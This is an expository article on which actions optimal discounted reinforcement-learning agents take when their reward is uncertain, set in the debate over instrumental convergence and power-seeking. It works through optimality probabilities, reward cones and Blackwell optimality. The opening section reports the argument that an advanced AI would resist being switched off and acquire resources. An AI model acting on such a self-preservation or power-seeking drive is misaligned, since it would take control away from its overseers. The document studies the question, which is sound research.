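# Which policies discounted reinforcement learning agents adopt when their reward is uncertain

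## What does the agent optimise, and who is uncertain about its reward?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning about agents that act in an environment and receive a number, the reward, at each step. The agent's task is to find a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible over time, and in most of the theory a reward counts for less the later it comes. If we know the environment, the reward and how steeply the agent discounts the future, we can compute what an ideal agent would do. Often we don't know the reward, but we can still ask which actions are probably best, because in some environments one action is best for far more reward functions than another.

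### Where the question came from

The question grew out of an informal argument about advanced AI. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example, in a lecture on the paper that he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a chess robot. A robot whose only goal is to play chess has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could then play no more chess. It also has a reason to acquire matter and energy, which help with almost any goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate goals raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.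 Survival, for example, would help an agent whose final goal was to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to compute digits of pi. Other researchers answered that such fears read human motives into machines. Thorstad (2026), a critic of the thesis, thinks in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that theorists turned to formal proofs because the informal arguments had failed to persuade. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) supplied the most influential of these proofs in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They set out to show when most reward functions favour the same actions in a standard mathematical model of an environment.

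### The environment and the agent

The model is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal companion to the paper by Turner and his co-authors, uses the example of Pac-Man, where the state is the whole game screen and the action is a move of the joystick.

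Textbooks usually count the reward and the discount rate as parts of the MDP, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. Turner and colleagues leave both out and use a "rewardless MDP", because they want to keep the environment fixed while the reward varies.

A very small MDP, which we call the fork, is enough to show most of what matters. The agent starts at state s₀, where it can go left to state x or right to a hub, h. At h it chooses between states y and z. The states x, y and z are terminal, so once the agent reaches one of them, it stays there and collects that state's reward at every later step. All moves in the fork are deterministic, although the theory also allows for chance.

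A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. "Go Left at s₀, and pick y at h" is a policy for the fork, even though an agent that follows it from the start never reaches h. The fork has four policies, because only s₀ and h offer a choice. As *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) notes, discounted problems always have an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and stays the same over time, so rules that take account of the past or change over time bring no gain.

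The reward function R assigns a number to each state. If R(x) = 0.6, the agent receives 0.6 for every step it spends at x, whatever action it takes there. Many treatments let the reward depend on the action too, but state-based reward is simpler and lets us write the whole reward function as a reward vector r, with one number per state.

The discount rate γ is a number from 0 up to 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its undiscounted value, and at γ = 0.1 it counts for 0.01. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls agents with γ near 0 short-sighted. The usual measure of how far ahead an agent looks is the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9, 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and barely more than one step at γ = 0.1.

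There are two ways to understand that formula. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* treats discounting as a risk that the process stops. After each step it continues with probability γ, so 1/(1−γ) is the average number of steps before it ends. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* relates the horizon to the time a reward takes to lose half its value. That time is about 6.6 steps at γ = 0.9 and 69 steps at γ = 0.99, roughly two thirds of the horizon in both cases (the ratio changes when γ is small). Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight and later steps carry the other 35%.

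The value of a policy from a given state is the discounted sum of the rewards that it earns from there, or the average of that sum if chance plays a part:

V = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that the agent passes through. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the value can't exceed 1/(1−γ), which is the sum for an agent that collects 1 at every step forever.

A policy is optimal for a given reward function and discount rate if no other policy has a higher value from any state. The optimal policy set contains all such policies. It always has at least one member, and it has several when policies tie. In the fork, for example, if R(y) = R(z), then picking y and picking z at the hub are equally good, and the set includes policies that do either.

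Turner and colleagues use optimal policies as an idealised model of highly intelligent agents, and they admit that policies learned in practice are rarely optimal. In May 2023 Turner added a much harsher note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He stood by its narrow technical claims but called its picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning "cripplingly unrealistic". The mathematics defines exactly what the agent optimises, but whether a trained system optimises its reward in that sense is an empirical question.

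### Value as visits times reward

We can group the sum of discounted rewards by state instead of by step. For each state, we count the agent's visits, weighting a visit at step t by γᵗ, and multiply the count by the state's reward. The list of these discounted counts is the visit distribution, f. From the start of the fork, only three visit distributions are possible, because the two policies that go Left visit the same states.

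| Course of action | s₀ | h | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | γ/(1−γ) | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then y | 1 | γ | 0 | γ²/(1−γ) | 0 |
| Right, then z | 1 | γ | 0 | 0 | γ²/(1−γ) |

The entry for x under Left comes from the agent's arrival at step 1 and its stay from then on: γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ). An agent that goes Right reaches its terminal state one step later, so the series starts at γ² instead. Every row adds up to 1/(1−γ), because the agent is always somewhere. (Some authors multiply the counts by 1−γ so that they add up to 1 and form a true probability distribution; *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this, and counts pairs of states and actions.)

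The value of a policy is the dot product of two lists, V = f·r, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The environment, the policy and the discount rate determine f, and the reward appears only in r.

The value of any one policy is therefore linear in the reward. If we double all rewards, the policy's value doubles. If we add two reward functions, the policy's value under the sum is the sum of its values under each. If we add a constant c to the reward of every state, every policy gains c/(1−γ), so the ranking of policies does not change. All of this also holds when transitions are random. If Right worked only nine times in ten and otherwise dropped the agent at x, the visit distribution of "Right, then y" would be 0.9 times its row in the table plus 0.1 times the row for Left, and value would still be visits times reward.

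Each policy's value is a product f·r, which is linear in the reward r. The optimal value is the largest of these products, and it is generally not linear in r because which product is largest can change as r changes.

### When is Right optimal?

Reading the values off the table, Left earns

R(s₀) + γ/(1−γ) · R(x),

and Right, followed by the better choice at the hub, earns

R(s₀) + γR(h) + γ²/(1−γ) · max(R(y), R(z)).

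The reward of the start state appears in both and cancels. Multiply what remains by (1−γ)/γ, which is positive for any γ strictly between 0 and 1, and the comparison becomes a simple rule. Right is optimal exactly when

(1−γ)R(h) + γ·max(R(y), R(z)) ≥ R(x).

The left-hand side is a weighted average. The hub has weight 1−γ and the chosen terminal state has weight γ, because the agent passes through the hub once and then stays in the terminal state forever. When γ is close to 0, the agent mainly compares h with x, the two states one step away, and when γ is close to 1, it mainly compares x with the better of y and z.

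Suppose R(s₀) = 0, R(h) = 0.2, R(x) = 0.6, R(y) = 0.9 and R(z) = 0.3. At γ = 0.1 the left-hand side is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27, which is less than 0.6, so the agent goes Left. At γ = 0.9 it is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.83, so the agent goes Right and then picks y. Calculating the unscaled values from the visit distributions gives the same result. At γ = 0.9, Left has a value of 9 × 0.6 = 5.4, while "Right, then y" has a value of 0.9 × 0.2 + 8.1 × 0.9 = 7.47. Changing γ alone reverses the agent's choice, and the two options tie at γ = 4/7.

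### Two kinds of uncertainty

So far the rewards have been known. "The reward is uncertain" can mean that the agent knows which reward function it optimises but an observer doesn't, or that the agent itself doesn't know. The fork shows how much these two cases differ.

The agent in this example is a delivery robot with a parcel, and its discount factor is γ = 0.9. The reward per step is 0.6 in state x, the general post room, and 0.2 in state h, a lobby. States y and z are two offices. The parcel belongs in one of them, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The reward per step is 0.9 in the right office and 0.3 in the wrong one.

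An onlooker can't see the label on the parcel but knows that the robot can, so she has two reward functions to consider. If the parcel is for y, Right scores 0.83 against 0.6, by the calculation above. If it is for z, the rewards of y and z swap, which leaves the maximum unchanged, so Right again scores 0.83. She can therefore be certain that the robot will go Right, though she can't tell which office it will enter.

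If the label is smudged so that the robot can't read it either, and nothing in the lobby will help, the robot has to commit to one policy without knowing which reward function is true. Because value is linear in reward, a policy's expected value is its visit distribution times the average reward vector. Each office is worth 0.6 on average, so going Right has an expected value of 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56, and the robot goes Left. Both reward functions that the robot considers possible favour Right, but Left is the better choice because the robot can't exploit the good office without knowing which one it is.

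So the same probabilities over the same reward functions call for two different calculations. The onlooker finds the optimal policy for each reward function separately and then adds up the probabilities of those that favour a given action; this total is the action's optimality probability. The unsure robot averages the rewards first and optimises once. (If it could learn more on the way, say from a directory in the lobby, it would need a third calculation that takes the prospect of learning into account.)

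Turner and colleagues consider an observer who is uncertain about the agent's reward. They describe someone who deploys a system in a known environment without knowing the exact form of its reward shaping (extra reward that designers add to guide learning) or its intrinsic motivation (such as a bonus for curiosity). They also mention people who reason about future agents whose details nobody knows yet. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, likewise uses randomly generated goals to represent our ignorance of an agent's final goals, and assumes that the agent acts on whatever goals it has.

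Thorstad's restatement of the theory blurs this distinction. It assigns the probabilities over reward functions to the agent and derives from them the agent's own degree of belief that an action is optimal. The formula is the same and holds as a statement about belief, but it doesn't determine what such an agent would do. The robot with the smudged label goes Left even though it is certain that Right is optimal for its true reward function, whichever that is.

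## How probable is it that a given action is optimal?

The onlooker who watched the delivery robot had only two reward functions to check. Usually there are infinitely many, so she needs a probability distribution over them, which we call D, or her prior. An action's optimality probability depends on D.

Turner and colleagues first define optimality probability for visit distributions, given a fixed starting state and discount rate. A visit distribution f is optimal for the reward vector r if f·r is at least as large as f′·r for every other visit distribution f′ that the agent could achieve from that state. The optimality probability of f is the chance that f is optimal for a random r from D. For a set of visit distributions, it is the chance that at least one member is optimal. An action's optimality probability is that of the set of visit distributions of all policies that take the action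 in the starting state. In the parcel example at γ = 0.9, "Right, then y" and "Right, then z" each have probability 1/2, and Right has probability 1.

Actions that tie for best all count as optimal, so the actions' probabilities of being optimal can add up to more than 1. If D has a density (so any single point or flat slice has probability zero), ties have probability zero and the sum is exactly 1. When γ = 0, every policy is optimal, because reward depends on the state the agent is already in and later rewards have no weight. Turner and colleagues therefore define this probability at γ = 0 as its limit as γ shrinks towards 0.

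### The rewards that favour a policy form a cone

A reward function is a point in a space with one axis per state (five for the fork). Because value is linear in reward, each comparison f·r ≥ f′·r holds on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. (*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning with uncertain models, bases its whole treatment of uncertain rewards on the same linearity.) The reward functions that make f optimal are those that satisfy every such comparison. They form a convex cone, so doubling a reward function in the cone or averaging two of them gives another in the cone.

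The fork has three cones, one for each row of the earlier table of visit distributions. The boundary between "Right, then y" and "Right, then z" is R(y) = R(z) at every discount rate. The boundary between Left and "Right, then y" is R(x) = (1−γ)R(h) + γR(y), which tilts as γ changes. The optimality probability of a visit distribution is the probability of its cone under D.

Some cones are so thin that they hold no probability at all. Turner and colleagues give an example with two states, which we can call a and b. In either state the agent can stay put or move to the other one. Starting from a, it has three possible visit distributions:

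| Course of action | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at a | 1/(1−γ) | 0 |
| Move to b and stay | 1 | γ/(1−γ) |
| Alternate forever | 1/(1−γ²) | γ/(1−γ²) |

The third row is a weighted average of the first two, with weight γ/(1+γ) on the first and 1/(1+γ) on the second. At γ = 0.9, for example, alternating gives about 5.26 discounted visits to a and 4.74 to b, which is about 0.47 times (10, 0) plus 0.53 times (1, 9). The value of alternating is therefore the same weighted average of the other two values, so it can't exceed the larger of them. Alternating is optimal only if a and b have the same reward, in which case all three courses are equally good.

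A visit distribution is non-dominated if it is strictly better than all its rivals for at least one reward function at some discount rate, and dominated otherwise. All three visit distributions in the fork are non-dominated, because each is strictly best when its own terminal state has reward 1 and every other state has reward 0. If the agent had a third action at the hub that led to y or z on a coin toss, the new visit distribution would be dominated.

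The definition must require a visit distribution to be *strictly* best. Turner and colleagues contrast it with an earlier definition by Regan and Boutilier, who call a visit distribution non-dominated if it is optimal for some reward function in a given set. Alternating would meet that weaker condition if the set included a reward function with R(a) = R(b).

The onlooker can ignore dominated visit distributions, since the optimal value is always the largest value among the non-dominated ones. If the rewards of the states are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, the visit distributions with a positive probability of being optimal at discount rates between 0 and 1 are exactly the non-dominated ones. An agent that is itself unsure of the reward may still need to consider the dominated ones. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives an example in which the agent guards against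 the worst reward function in a set and does best by randomising half and half.

### The fork with uniform rewards

Now let the reward of every state be an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. By our earlier rule, Right is optimal when R(x) is no larger than

(1−γ)R(h) + γ·max(R(y), R(z)).

Call this number t. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is independent of R(x). The chance that a uniform draw falls at or below t is simply t, so the probability that Right is optimal is the average value of t. The average of R(h) is 1/2 and the average of the larger of two uniform draws is 2/3, so

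P(Right) = (1−γ)·1/2 + γ·2/3 = 1/2 + γ/6.

The probability that "Right" is optimal rises from 0.5 in the limit γ = 0 to about 0.52 at γ = 0.1 and 0.65 at γ = 0.9, and it approaches 2/3 as γ approaches 1. By symmetry, "Right, then y" and "Right, then z" are each optimal with half this probability. In an early version of their paper, Turner and colleagues report the same probabilities for a small example of their own, as (3−γ)/6 for one option and (3+γ)/12 for each of the other two.

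So a patient agent probably goes Right, but "probably" means odds of about two to one at best. The odds improve if the hub leads to more terminal states. With k of them, the average of the best reward is k/(k+1), and the probability becomes

P(Right) = (1−γ)/2 + γk/(k+1).

| End states behind the hub | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
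| 3 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Adding end states barely raises the probability that Right is optimal for a short-sighted agent. However many we add, P(Right) can't exceed (1+γ)/2, which is 0.55 at γ = 0.1. This is because the hub's reward gets most of the weight, and the hub is no better than x on average.

### Larger environments

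The probability is easy to calculate for the fork because one side of the inequality is a single uniform draw. In most environments the cones have many faces and this shortcut isn't available, but the onlooker can estimate the probability by simulation. She repeatedly draws a reward function from D, solves the MDP for it, and notes which action is optimal in the state of interest. Her estimate for each action is the share of draws in which it is optimal.

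The number of draws needed depends on the desired precision, not on the size of the environment. If the true probability is 0.65, then 10,000 draws give a standard error of about 0.005, and halving that takes four times as many draws. Most of the computation goes into solving the MDP for each draw. Value iteration, a standard method, starts from a guess at each state's optimal value and repeatedly replaces it with the state's reward plus γ times the highest expected value of the next state under any action. Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Cutting the error to a thousandth takes 66 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and nearly 700 at γ = 0.99, so patient agents take more computation to simulate. One sweep takes up to |S|²|A| multiplications, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99 and 10,000 draws, the total is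 roughly 7 × 10¹³ multiplications, though far fewer if each action can lead to only a few states.

*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) also maps the cones directly, for rewards confined to a bounded region, where each cone becomes a convex polytope (a solid with flat faces). The algorithm finds the optimal policy for one reward function, computes the faces of that policy's polytope, steps across each face to a new reward function, and solves the MDP again there. The result is a graph with one node for each non-dominated policy and an edge between any two whose polytopes share a face. For the fork, the graph would be a triangle, with one node per visit distribution from s₀. Under a uniform prior, an option's probability of being optimal is its polytope's share of the total volume. Exact volumes quickly become impractical to compute as the number of states grows,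 so the map is most useful for small problems or for finding which policies could be optimal at all. For small deterministic MDPs with uniform rewards, Turner and colleagues point to published code that computes optimality probabilities.

### When does the discount rate matter?

In the fork, P(Right) rises with γ, and for one reward function we saw earlier, the agent switches from Left to Right at γ = 4/7. In the two-state example, the discount rate makes no difference, because the agent should always go to whichever state has the higher reward and stay there.

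Turner and colleagues prove exactly which deterministic environments are of which kind, in a theorem from the same early version of their paper. Write Ch(s) for the states that the agent can reach from s in one step. There is a reward function whose optimal action at s₀ changes with γ if and only if we can find two states s₁ and s₁′ in Ch(s₀), and a state s₂′ that is in Ch(s₁′) but not in Ch(s₁), such that at least one of these holds:

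- s₂′ is not in Ch(s₀), or
- neither s₁ nor s₁′ is in Ch(s₁).

Informally, it must be possible to make the agent choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The fork meets both conditions, which correspond to switches in opposite directions as the agent becomes more patient. The first condition holds with s₁ = x, s₁′ = h and s₂′ = y. The agent can reach y only through the hub, so if y has a high reward and the hub a low one, the agent goes Left when impatient and Right when patient. The second holds with s₁ = h and s₁′ = s₂′ = x. The agent can't stay at the hub or get from there to x, so if the hub has a high reward and the states after it have none, the agent goes Right only when impatient. For example, if R(h) = 1, R(x) = 0.6 and R(y) = R(z) = 0, the agent goes Right below γ = 0.4 and Left above it.

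To see why the theorem needs these conditions, suppose that both fail because s₀ leads directly to s₂′ and the agent can stay at s₁. Suppose also that an impatient agent prefers s₁, which has a higher reward than s₁′, and that a patient agent switches to the path through s₁′ to s₂′. For the patient agent, that path must be at least as good as staying at s₁ forever, so its average discounted reward per step is higher than the reward of s₁′. But then s₁′ lowers the path's average, and the agent would do better to go straight to s₂′, so it never switches to s₁′. A similar argument works if the agent can move from s₁ to s₁′ instead of staying.

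The discount rate is also irrelevant when an agent chooses directly among terminal states. But most deterministic environments have some detour or delay that satisfies the theorem, and Turner and colleagues expect the vast majority to allow switches.

The theorem guarantees that some reward function produces a switch, but it doesn't establish how common such functions are. In the fork, the score of Right changes linearly from R(h) to max(R(y), R(z)) as γ goes from 0 to 1, so the optimal first move changes at most once, and only when R(x) lies between those two values. If the rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, this happens for one third of reward functions. A quarter switch from Left to Right, and a twelfth switch from Right to Left. The difference, 1/6, is the increase in P(Right) from 1/2 to 2/3.

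The discount rate changes the size of the cones, but it never adds or removes a non-dominated policy. Turner and colleagues show that for any reward function and discount rate, we can construct another reward function that has the same optimal policies at a different discount rate. To do this, we keep the optimal values of all states fixed and solve for the rewards that produce them. In our numerical example at γ = 0.9, the hub had reward 0.2 and optimal value 8.3. To make an agent with γ = 0.1 behave the same way, we have to raise the hub's reward to 7.4 to make up for the heavier discounting of what lies beyond it. An observer who sees only which policy the agent follows therefore can't tell a patient agent from a short-sighted one with different rewards.

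### How far does the answer depend on the prior?

Even when rewards are independent and identically distributed, the shape of their distribution affects how likely an action is to be optimal at intermediate discount rates. Turner and colleagues give an example with two actions that are equally likely to be optimal under uniform rewards. When they make high rewards more common, by letting the chance of a reward below u be u² instead of u, one of the actions is optimal with probability (10 + 3γ − 3γ²)/20, or about 0.54 at γ = 0.5.

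A more extreme distribution makes Left more likely to be optimal in the fork. Let each state's reward fall short of 1 by a random amount, and let these shortfalls range over hundreds of orders of magnitude, with every order equally likely. The shortfall of Right then comes almost entirely from the worse of the hub and the better terminal state behind it. Right wins only if x is worse than both, which happens in 10 of the 24 possible rankings of x, h, y and z, so P(Right) is about 0.42 at any ordinary discount rate. The second terminal state still helps Right, but the agent has to pass through the hub, and a large shortfall there can outweigh everything else. For any continuous distribution of independent, identically distributed rewards, P(Right) still tends to 1/2 as γ goes to 0 and to 2/3 as γ goes to 1.

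P(Right) also depends on whether the rewards of y and z are independent. If y and z always had the same reward, the hub would in effect lead to one terminal state, and under uniform rewards P(Right) would drop back to 1/2. The number of terminal states is partly the modeller's choice. She could model an office as ten states, one for each desk, but giving the desks independent rewards amounts to assuming that the agent may care very much which desk it ends up at.

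If the prior treats the states differently, the probability that Right is optimal can be anything from 0 to 1. If all the probability is on the reward function that gives 1 at x and 0 elsewhere, Left is certain to be optimal at every discount rate between 0 and 1, no matter how many states lie behind the hub. If the onlooker instead gives probability p to that reward function and spreads the rest over uniform rewards as before, then P(Right) = (1−p)(1/2 + γ/6). At γ = 0.9, Left is then more likely to be optimal than Right once p exceeds about 0.23. With 100 end states behind the hub, p has to exceed about 0.47.

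Such a prior is often the sensible one for a designed system, because people usually choose a reward function with some outcome in mind. An onlooker who knows that the robot's designers wanted it in the post room should expect it to go Left. To address this dependence on the prior, Turner and colleagues compare each prior with all its rearrangements among the states, since for every prior concentrated on x there is one concentrated on y and another on z.

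## What does it mean to be optimal at every sufficiently high discount rate?

In the first numerical example of the fork (R(h) = 0.2, R(x) = 0.6, R(y) = 0.9, R(z) = 0.3), the agent goes Left when the discount rate γ is below 4/7 and Right when it is above 4/7, however close γ comes to 1. Anyone who knows these rewards and knows that γ is above 4/7 can therefore predict the agent's choice without knowing γ exactly. This is useful because the discount rate is often arbitrary. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, point out that some applications use γ only to make a learning algorithm converge or to reduce the noise in its estimates.

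A policy is Blackwell-optimal if, for some discount rate below 1, it is optimal at that rate and at every higher rate below 1. As before, "optimal" means optimal from every state. In the example, the only Blackwell-optimal policy is to go Right and pick y. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962), the mathematician David Blackwell studied the problem without discounting, where γ = 1 and the total reward is usually infinite, by treating it as the limit of the discounted problems.

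### Why a Blackwell-optimal policy always exists

Blackwell proved that in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, the optimal policy stops switching once γ is close enough to 1. This needs proof because the policy could in principle keep switching as γ rises, with the switches closer and closer together near 1. The proof that Grand-Clément and Petrik outline has three steps.

First, fix a policy and ask how its value depends on γ. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under that policy, r the reward vector, and v the list of the policy's values from each state. The value from a state is its reward plus γ times the average value of the next state, so

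v = r + γPv, or (I − γP)v = r,

where I is the identity matrix. This is a system of linear equations, and Cramer's rule gives each entry of v as one determinant divided by another. Both determinants are polynomials in γ. With n states, the one on top has degree at most n−1 and the one below has degree at most n. The value of "Right, then y", for instance, is a polynomial in γ divided by 1−γ.

Second, subtract the values of two policies from the same starting state. The difference is again a ratio of polynomials, and its numerator has degree at most 2n−1. So either the two policies are equally good at every discount rate, or they tie at no more than 2n−1 discount rates. In the example, the value of Left minus that of "Right, then y" is

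γ(0.4 − 0.7γ)/(1−γ),

which is zero at γ = 0 and γ = 4/7 and nowhere else below 1. Everything depends on this algebraic form. The function (1−γ)·sin(1/(1−γ)), for comparison, crosses zero infinitely often before γ reaches 1. If the difference between two policies behaved like that, the better one would change forever.

Third, there are only finitely many policies (at most |A|ⁿ for |A| actions) and finitely many starting states, so we can list every discount rate below 1 at which any two policies tie, leaving out pairs that always tie. Because the list is finite, it has a largest member, which is below 1. Between that number and 1, no difference between two policies' values changes sign, so the ranking of the policies from each state stays the same. Any policy that is optimal at one discount rate in this range is optimal throughout it, and is therefore Blackwell-optimal.

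The same argument shows that the whole set of optimal policies stops changing once the discount rate is high enough. It doesn't show where the last change happens, because the list also contains rates at which two suboptimal policies tie, and those ties don't affect which policies are optimal. The last change happens at the Blackwell threshold, which can be well below the largest rate on the list. With infinitely many states, the third step fails, and the theorem can fail too.

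### Average optimality ignores what happens on the way

Using the long-run average reward is a more direct way to remove discounting. This average, called the policy's gain, is the limit of its average reward over the first T steps as T grows without limit. A policy is average-optimal if no other policy has a higher gain from any state.

In the fork, the gain of each course of action is the reward of the terminal state where the agent ends up. Suppose R(s₀) = 0, R(h) = 0.2, R(x) = R(y) = 0.6 and R(z) = 0.3. For the delivery robot, the post room and office y are then equally good, and the lobby is worse. Left has a gain of 0.6, and so does Right if the robot then picks y, so both actions are average-optimal. But going Right earns the robot 0.4 less during its one step in the lobby. This loss lowers the average over T steps by 0.4/T, which vanishes as T grows, so Right would still be average-optimal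 if the loss were a million. In discounted value, however, Left is ahead by 0.4γ at every discount rate, so only Left is Blackwell-optimal. The full Blackwell-optimal policy is to go Left from the start and pick y from the lobby, because the policy has to be optimal from the lobby as well.

Every Blackwell-optimal policy is average-optimal, though not every average-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. Multiplying a policy's discounted value by 1−γ and letting γ approach 1 gives its gain. A policy with a higher gain from some state would therefore have a higher discounted value from that state at all discount rates close enough to 1.

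A tiny change in a policy can also drastically change its average reward, or gain, which Grand-Clément and Petrik mention as a difficulty for learning methods that improve a policy by small adjustments. For example, an agent might be able to stay in a state for a reward of 1 per step or leave for a terminal state worth 0. If it always stays, its gain is 1. If it leaves with probability one in a million at each step, its gain is 0, because it will eventually leave. At γ = 0.99, the discounted values of these two policies are 100 and about 99.99.

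### Gain, bias and the higher orders

Between average optimality and Blackwell optimality there is a ladder of stricter and stricter criteria. To see it, write ρ = (1−γ)/γ, a kind of interest rate that falls to 0 as γ rises to 1. When ρ is small enough, we can expand the value of any policy as a series,

γV = g/ρ + b + y₁ρ + y₂ρ² + …

*Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes* (2016) calls this the Blackwell series expansion and uses it to relate discounted optimality to average optimality. The factor γ on the left is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

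The first coefficient, g, is the gain, and the second, b, is the bias, which measures what the agent earns on the way. We get the bias by subtracting the gain from the reward at each step and adding up the differences. If the running sum oscillates forever, we take its long-run average. In the tied fork, an agent that goes Left receives 0 at the start and 0.6 from then on, so its bias is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. An agent that goes Right also falls 0.4 short of the gain in the lobby, so its bias is −1. At γ = 0.99, the first two terms of the series add up to 58.8 for Left and 58.4 for Right, close to the exact values of γV, which are 58.81 and 58.41.

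When ρ is close to 0, the term g/ρ outweighs all the later terms, so a very patient agent compares gains first. If the gains tie, it compares biases. If the biases tie too, it compares the next coefficients, and so on.

Policies with equal gain and bias can still differ in discounted value. In a modified version of the fork, each branch is a corridor of two rooms that ends in a terminal state worth 0.6. The rooms on the left have rewards 0.8 and then 0.4, and those on the right have 0.4 and then 0.8. Both routes have a gain of 0.6 and a bias of −0.6, because each has one room 0.2 above the gain and one 0.2 below it. The left route's discounted value is higher by 0.4γ(1−γ) because its better room comes first. This advantage approaches zero as γ approaches 1, but it is positive for every γ between 0 and 1, so only Left is Blackwell-optimal.

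The coefficient y₁ reflects this difference. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) defines each higher-order bias as the bias the policy would have if the reward at every state were minus the previous coefficient. Along the left corridor, the biases of successive states are −0.6, 0, −0.2 and then 0 forever, which add up to −0.8, so y₁ = 0.8. Along the right corridor, they are −0.6, 0, 0.2 and then 0 forever, so y₁ = 0.4.

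The optimal sets are nested. We start with all policies and keep those with the highest gain from every state. Among these we keep the ones with the highest bias, then those with the highest y₁, and continue up the orders. Arthur Veinott showed in the 1960s that the policies that remain after every order are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. When the discount rate is close to 1, ρ is small, and the first coefficient in which two series differ determines which is larger. A policy that remains after every order is therefore at least as good as any other at all discount rates close enough to 1, while a policy eliminated at some order is worse than some other policy at all such rates.

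With n states, we only have to check the first n + 1 of the infinitely many levels, counting gain as the first, so six are enough for the fork. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe a method based on Veinott's equations that solves three linear programs per level. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, but the method is intricate, and they knew of no public implementation.

### Two meanings of γ = 1

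The difference between these criteria affects how to read Turner and colleagues, who define optimality at γ = 1 in two ways. They first define the optimal policy set at γ = 1 as the limit of the optimal policy sets as γ approaches 1. They say that a sequence of policy sets converges when the sets stop changing. By the proof above, the optimal policy sets do stop changing, and their limit is the set of Blackwell-optimal policies.

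Later in the same paper, Turner and colleagues use average optimality. They multiply each visit distribution by 1−γ and let γ approach 1, which gives the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. In the fork, each course of action has a share of 1 at its terminal state, so the start and the hub no longer count. A policy is average-optimal if, from every state, it maximizes the sum of the rewards weighted by these shares. In the tied fork, the limit set contains only Left, while the average-optimal set also contains policies that go Right. Turner and colleagues write that optimal policies at γ = 1 ignore the rewards on the way, which is true of average-optimal policies but not of those in the limit set.

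Average optimality and Blackwell optimality can differ even for an onlooker whose prior has a density. Exact ties in reward then have probability zero, so the two agree in the fork. Under uniform rewards, Right is optimal in either sense with probability 2/3. But some ties come from the layout of the environment and hold for every reward function. We can add a second lobby to the fork, with its own door from s₀, from which the agent can also reach y and z. Both lobbies lead to the same terminal states, so they always have the same gain, and each door is average-optimal with probability 2/3. Between the two, a Blackwell-optimal agent takes the lobby with the higher reward, so each door is Blackwell-optimal with probability only 1/3.

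In general, an action is at least as likely to be average-optimal as Blackwell-optimal, and more likely wherever several routes lead to the same place. Turner and colleagues warn that their main theorem for average reward shows where agents tend to end up, not which actions they take to get there. They leave the link between average optimality and optimality at γ close to 1 to future work.

### Should an agent that doesn't discount use this criterion?

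So far we have treated Blackwell optimality as a convenient limit. In *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes*, Jonsson (2022) asks which criterion an agent should use if it doesn't discount at all, and starts from which streams of rewards the agent should prefer.

A natural first idea is overtaking: a policy is best if its accumulated reward eventually catches up with that of any rival and never falls behind again. The trouble is that there may be no such policy. In Jonsson's example, the agent chooses between the streams

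u = 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … and w = c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …

where w is u delayed by one step, with a payment c to fill the gap. The lead of u over w alternates between 2−c and −c. If c lies between 0 and 2, neither stream stays ahead. Average reward has the opposite fault. Both streams average 1 per step, so it treats them as equal even if c is enormous.

A criterion in between takes the average of the lead over time, which here is 1−c, and prefers u if c is below 1. In finite MDPs this amounts to comparing gains first and then biases. Jonsson shows that three axioms lead to this criterion for all streams that stationary policies produce (policies that use the same rule at every step):

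- Monotonicity: a stream that is better at some step and worse at none is better.
- Translation invariance: adding the same stream to both options doesn't change which is preferred.
- The compensation principle: if a stream has a long-run average, then delaying it by one step and receiving that average in the gap is exactly as good as not delaying it.

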